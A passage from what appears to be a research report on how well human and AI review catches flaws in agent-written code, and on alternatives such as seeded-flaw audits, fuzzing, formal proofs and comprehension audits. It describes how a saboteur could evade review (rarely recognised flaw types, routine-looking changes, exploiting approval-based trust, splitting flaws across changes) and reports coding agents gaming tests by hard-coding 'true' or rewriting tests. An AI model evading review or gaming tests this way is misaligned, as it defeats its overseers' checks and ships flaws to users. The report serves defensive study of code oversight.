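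The bound also applies only to flaws that the auditors find at the assumed rate, and a saboteur has a strong incentive to choose flaws that they find less often. For a type they find 8% of the time, a clean audit of 3,000 changes gives a bound of 1.25%, and for a type they never recognise, it gives no bound.

### Should people read the riskiest changes first?

Reviewers can catch more flaws with the same effort if they know where flaws are likely. Suppose 600 of the 3,000 changes touch risky code, such as code that handles logins or payments, and contain 90 of the 150 flaws. If people review all 600 and use their remaining 450 reviews on ordinary changes, about 110 flaws escape instead of 129.

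They could catch more flaws by using those 450 reviews for second readings of risky changes. A risky change has a 15% chance of being flawed, and the first reader misses 60% of flaws. If the second reader's misses are independent of the first's, the second reader catches 40% of the flaws that remain, so a second reading has a 3.6% chance of catching a flaw that the first reader missed (15% × 60% × 40%). A first reading of an ordinary change has a 1% chance of catching a flaw, because only 2.5% of ordinary changes are flawed (2.5% × 40%). With second readings of risky changes, about 98 flaws escape.

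Yang and colleagues recommend matching both human and automated review to the complexity of a change. They found that AI reviewers missed more bugs in larger and more mixed changes, and in changes meant to fix other bugs. A team can use this to see where its AI reviewer needs help, but they didn't test whether having people review those changes lets fewer flaws through.

Someone also has to sort the changes before anyone reads them, and a saboteur would try to make a dangerous change look routine. This could be easier if the sorting depends on past approvals. Hedwig, a coding agent built by Shukla and colleagues, decides when to check in with the developer by scoring each action on 13 features, including its size and security sensitivity. It checks in less often in parts of the code where the developer has approved similar actions, and five approvals can be enough for this to happen. An agent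 that had submitted many sound edits could therefore face less scrutiny when it submitted a sabotaged one.

Hedwig was tested on only 11 file edits, with simulated developers. When the simulated developer was cautious, Hedwig asked about all four edits that an AI judge considered worth asking about, plus two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences as written rules, asked about two of the four. A team that sorts changes by risk could protect itself somewhat by also reading a few "low-risk" changes at random, so that no author can count on avoiding review.

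### Do smaller changes help?

In Chromium OS, reviewers were more likely to miss flaws when a change touched more files, and AI reviewers have similar trouble. Splitting changes into smaller ones might therefore help reviewers catch more flaws, but no experiment described here tested this by giving reviewers the same code both whole and split up.

Splitting changes doesn't remove any flaws or reduce the number of lines to read. If the team in the example splits its 3,000 changes into 6,000 and can still read 35% of the code, raising the detection rate from 40% to 50% would cut escaped flaws only from 129 to 124.

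Adding layers of approval also means more waiting. apenwarr claims that each layer makes a process ten times slower, so a bug fix written in 30 minutes takes five hours to get through a colleague's review. apenwarr admits that this is a rule of thumb with no theory behind it. Most of those hours are spent waiting, which faster reading wouldn't fix.

Reviewing code in smaller pieces can also hide a flaw that depends on several parts of a program. One change might free memory early, and another might add code that uses that memory later. Each could look fine to a reviewer who sees only that change, and a saboteur could split a flaw this way.

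### Can a team raise its detection rate, and measure it?

Asking for a security review has the best experimental support of any option here. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, asking for one raised the share of reviewers who found at least one flaw from 24% to 72%. If a team's detection rate rose by the same amount, the number of escaped flaws in the example would fall from 137 to 112 at 35% coverage.

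The instruction takes almost no effort to write, but reviewers may spend longer on each change and raise more false alarms. A team might reserve it for risky changes, because the effect may wear off if it appears on every one.

A team can test whether any of this works on its own code by seeding flaws into changes awaiting review and counting how many its reviewers find. If they find 40 of 100, the true detection rate for flaws like those is probably between 30% and 50%. A team that reviews 1,050 changes a month and seeds 20 flaws a month would reach 100 flaws in five months.

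Bodkin and colleagues describe oversight red-teaming, a related proposal by Chan and colleagues in which a company directs an AI system to subvert the company's research and checks whether its usual oversight catches the attempt. This mainly tests automated oversight, but a team could test human reviewers the same way.

Reviewers should know that flaws are being seeded, which the Linux maintainers did not, and the team needs an automatic block that keeps seeded flaws out of the product even when a reviewer approves them. A harder problem is that the measured catch rate applies only to flaws like the seeded ones. Reviewers who expect seeded flaws may also read more carefully, which would be good for the software but would mean that the measured rate holds only while the seeding continues.

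### Which checks don't depend on reading the diff?

Tests are more informative when the author of the code can't influence them. Justin McCarthy, chief technology officer of the security company StrongDM, reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026) that his team's agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code. The team now often keeps its tests, which it calls scenarios, outside the codebase, and an AI model judges what share of the program's runs would satisfy a user.

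The team built working copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour. Building such copies is expensive, although McCarthy argues that agents have made them affordable. *How to Kill the Code Review* (Jain, 2026) suggests that independent tests could also come from the decisions a developer makes while talking to the agent. Jain's company, Aviator, sells a product for this kind of checking.

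Satisfied users are weak evidence of security, and even independent tests cover only what someone thought to ask.

Fuzzing (running a program on many automatically generated inputs) partly avoids this problem, because nobody has to choose the inputs. But a fuzzer can spend most of its time on unimportant parts of the program. In *Following Dragons*, Luu, Pasdar and colleagues (2026) used old review comments to direct a fuzzer. In one case, reviewers of the programming language PHP had debated whether a feature reserved memory safely. The researchers marked the relevant value in the code so that the fuzzer would favour inputs that changed it, and the fuzzer found a malformed setting that crashed PHP.

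This approach found 46 previously unknown bugs in PHP, even though another fuzzing service had been testing PHP continuously for years. Human review therefore has some value even when the code's author ignores a reviewer's comment. But the approach depends on reviewers noticing something worrying, so it would help less if people stopped reading the code.

Formal verification can cover every possible input. It uses a proof that the code meets a written specification, such as "the quantity function returns a number of at least 1 or reports an error." Testing the function on "3" doesn't show how it handles "-3", but a proof covers both. A program called a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so the author doesn't have to be trustworthy. An agent could write the code and the proof, and a person would need to read only the specification.

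The traditional obstacle to proving code correct is the work involved. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that they needed about 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Agents may greatly reduce this work, but a proof still needs a correct specification. If the specification for the class-times function requires touching classes to merge, the proof will succeed on the defective code. Most software has no precise specification at all, and a person could misread one just as they misread code.

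### Could auditors test whether people understand the code?

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test the people responsible for a piece of work instead of the work itself. Independent auditors choose a contribution, which might be a finished experiment or hundreds of related changes. At short notice, the people who directed it must attend a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes and explain how it works and why they built it that way. They can use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer questions.

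At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect of the work, though not everyone has to understand everything. If nobody can explain an aspect, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until someone can. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release software and has to withdraw affected versions.

The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, so a small sample can be enough. If teams would fail 25% of audits, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. A clean record is less informative, because 17 passes would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%, by the same reasoning as for sampled code.

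Nobody has piloted the audits, and Bodkin and colleagues call their own grading rules immature. Their evidence that audits might change behaviour is indirect, including a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated systems more. The audits would be expensive because auditors need to know the work almost as well as the people who did it. Bodkin and colleagues designed them for leading AI companies and leave ordinary software for later research.

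Developers can also understand code without finding its flaws. A developer could explain every line of the class-times function and still not consider the case where one class ends exactly when the next begins. Comprehension audits could show that a company's staff no longer understand what they are approving, but passing one wouldn't show that the code is sound.

### Can a team limit the damage instead?

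A team can also reduce the harm from flaws that reviewers miss by limiting what merged code can do. The shop could use a separate payment service that refuses any order with a negative quantity, so the missing check would cause a failed order instead of a loss. It could also block the code that displays pages from accessing passwords, and release each new version to a few customers first.

Freund caught the xz backdoor while it was mostly in pre-release software, which is some evidence for gradual release. But gradual release helps only if someone notices a problem in time.

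Limits on what code can access take work to build, and they block legitimate code that needs a new permission. They can't stop code from misusing access it needs, so a flaw in the payment service could still cost the shop money. The code that enforces the limits can also have flaws, like the one in the isolation program Wasmtime.

Even so, limits could make human review more effective by concentrating it on less code. A careful reader who can't keep up with 3,000 changes a month may still keep up with changes to one small payment service. Hedwig shows a simple way to protect such code, in which a developer forbids the agent to edit certain files and the surrounding tool enforces the rule regardless of the model's output.

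### Does a person still need to approve every change?

Some teams have already stopped requiring human code review. McCarthy's team forbids people from reviewing code. OpenAI's *harness engineering* describes a team in which people may review changes but don't have to, because agents now do almost all of the reviewing. Jain wants to replace line-by-line reading with a person comparing what the developer intended with evidence of what the software does. He advises teams to turn the recurring problems in their last 1,000 review comments into automatic checks before abolishing review.

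The figures in this report offer real support for this side. In the example with an AI reviewer, human reading at 35% coverage caught at most six more flaws a month. McCarthy's essay shows that a team can work this way, but it gives no defect rates, so it doesn't show that the results are safe. Jain overstates his case when he says that more than 30% of changes merge without review. The matching figure comes from a Faros analysis, which found that 31.3% more changes merged without review in periods of high AI adoption than in periods of low adoption.

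Hidden security tests could count against this view. If software from such teams passed its own scenarios but failed independent attacks, as most working solutions in SusVibes did, the automated checks would not be an adequate replacement for human review. It would also count against this view if human readers caught seeded flaws that had passed every automated check.

Others hold that a person must understand each change and take responsibility for it. Bodkin and colleagues take this position for AI research, at least until there is a strong case that automated oversight is safe. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticises StrongDM's approach for upending how people assign responsibility for software, and warns that existing regulations aren't ready for it. Ronacher argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that if machines can't be accountable,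 people need to be able to understand what machines produce.

Many open-source projects have adopted a version of this rule. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

This view would look weaker if people who could explain a change found no more seeded flaws, and repaired failures no faster, than people who couldn't. But it is also partly a claim about responsibility, which detection rates can't settle. A company can be liable for code that none of its employees has read. Ronacher compares this to the textile industry, where responsibility for bad cloth passed from the weaver to the factory, though he dislikes the prospect.

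The remaining view is that teams should produce only as much code as they can review. Zechner (2026), in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, recommends limiting how much code agents generate each day and writing the most important parts of a system by hand. Willison (2026) agrees with Zechner that code can quickly outgrow people's understanding of it. Ronacher describes a project, Pi, that automatically closes changes from untrusted contributors. *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns* (2026) argues that an agent's speed is a choice, although most discussions treat it as a given.

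In the example, a limit would reduce escaped flaws mostly by reducing output. With 1,050 reviews a month, the team could handle 1,500 changes at its original 70% coverage, and 54 flaws would escape instead of 129. The rate of escaped flaws per change would fall only from 4.3% to 3.6%, because reviewers would still miss 60% of the flaws in the changes they review.

The case for a limit therefore depends on what the other 1,500 changes are worth. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites figures from the analytics company GitClear that suggest heavy AI users produce about four times as much code but deliver only roughly a tenth more value. GitClear cautions that even that gain is partly due to stronger developers using AI more. If those figures are right, a limit would sacrifice little value. A limit would be hard to justify if the extra code gave users proportionally more of what they wanted without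 increasing the number of serious failures per feature.

McCarthy and Zechner also disagree about whether agents' errors accumulate. McCarthy believes that since late 2024, agents working on long tasks have tended to build on correct work, while Zechner believes that small errors pile up until neither people nor agents can repair the code. The experiment in which GPT-4o's repeated revisions made secure programs less secure supports Zechner, but it lacked the kind of outside checks that McCarthy uses. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by having current agents maintain the same software for a year, with and without human reviewers, and attacking each version as it came out.
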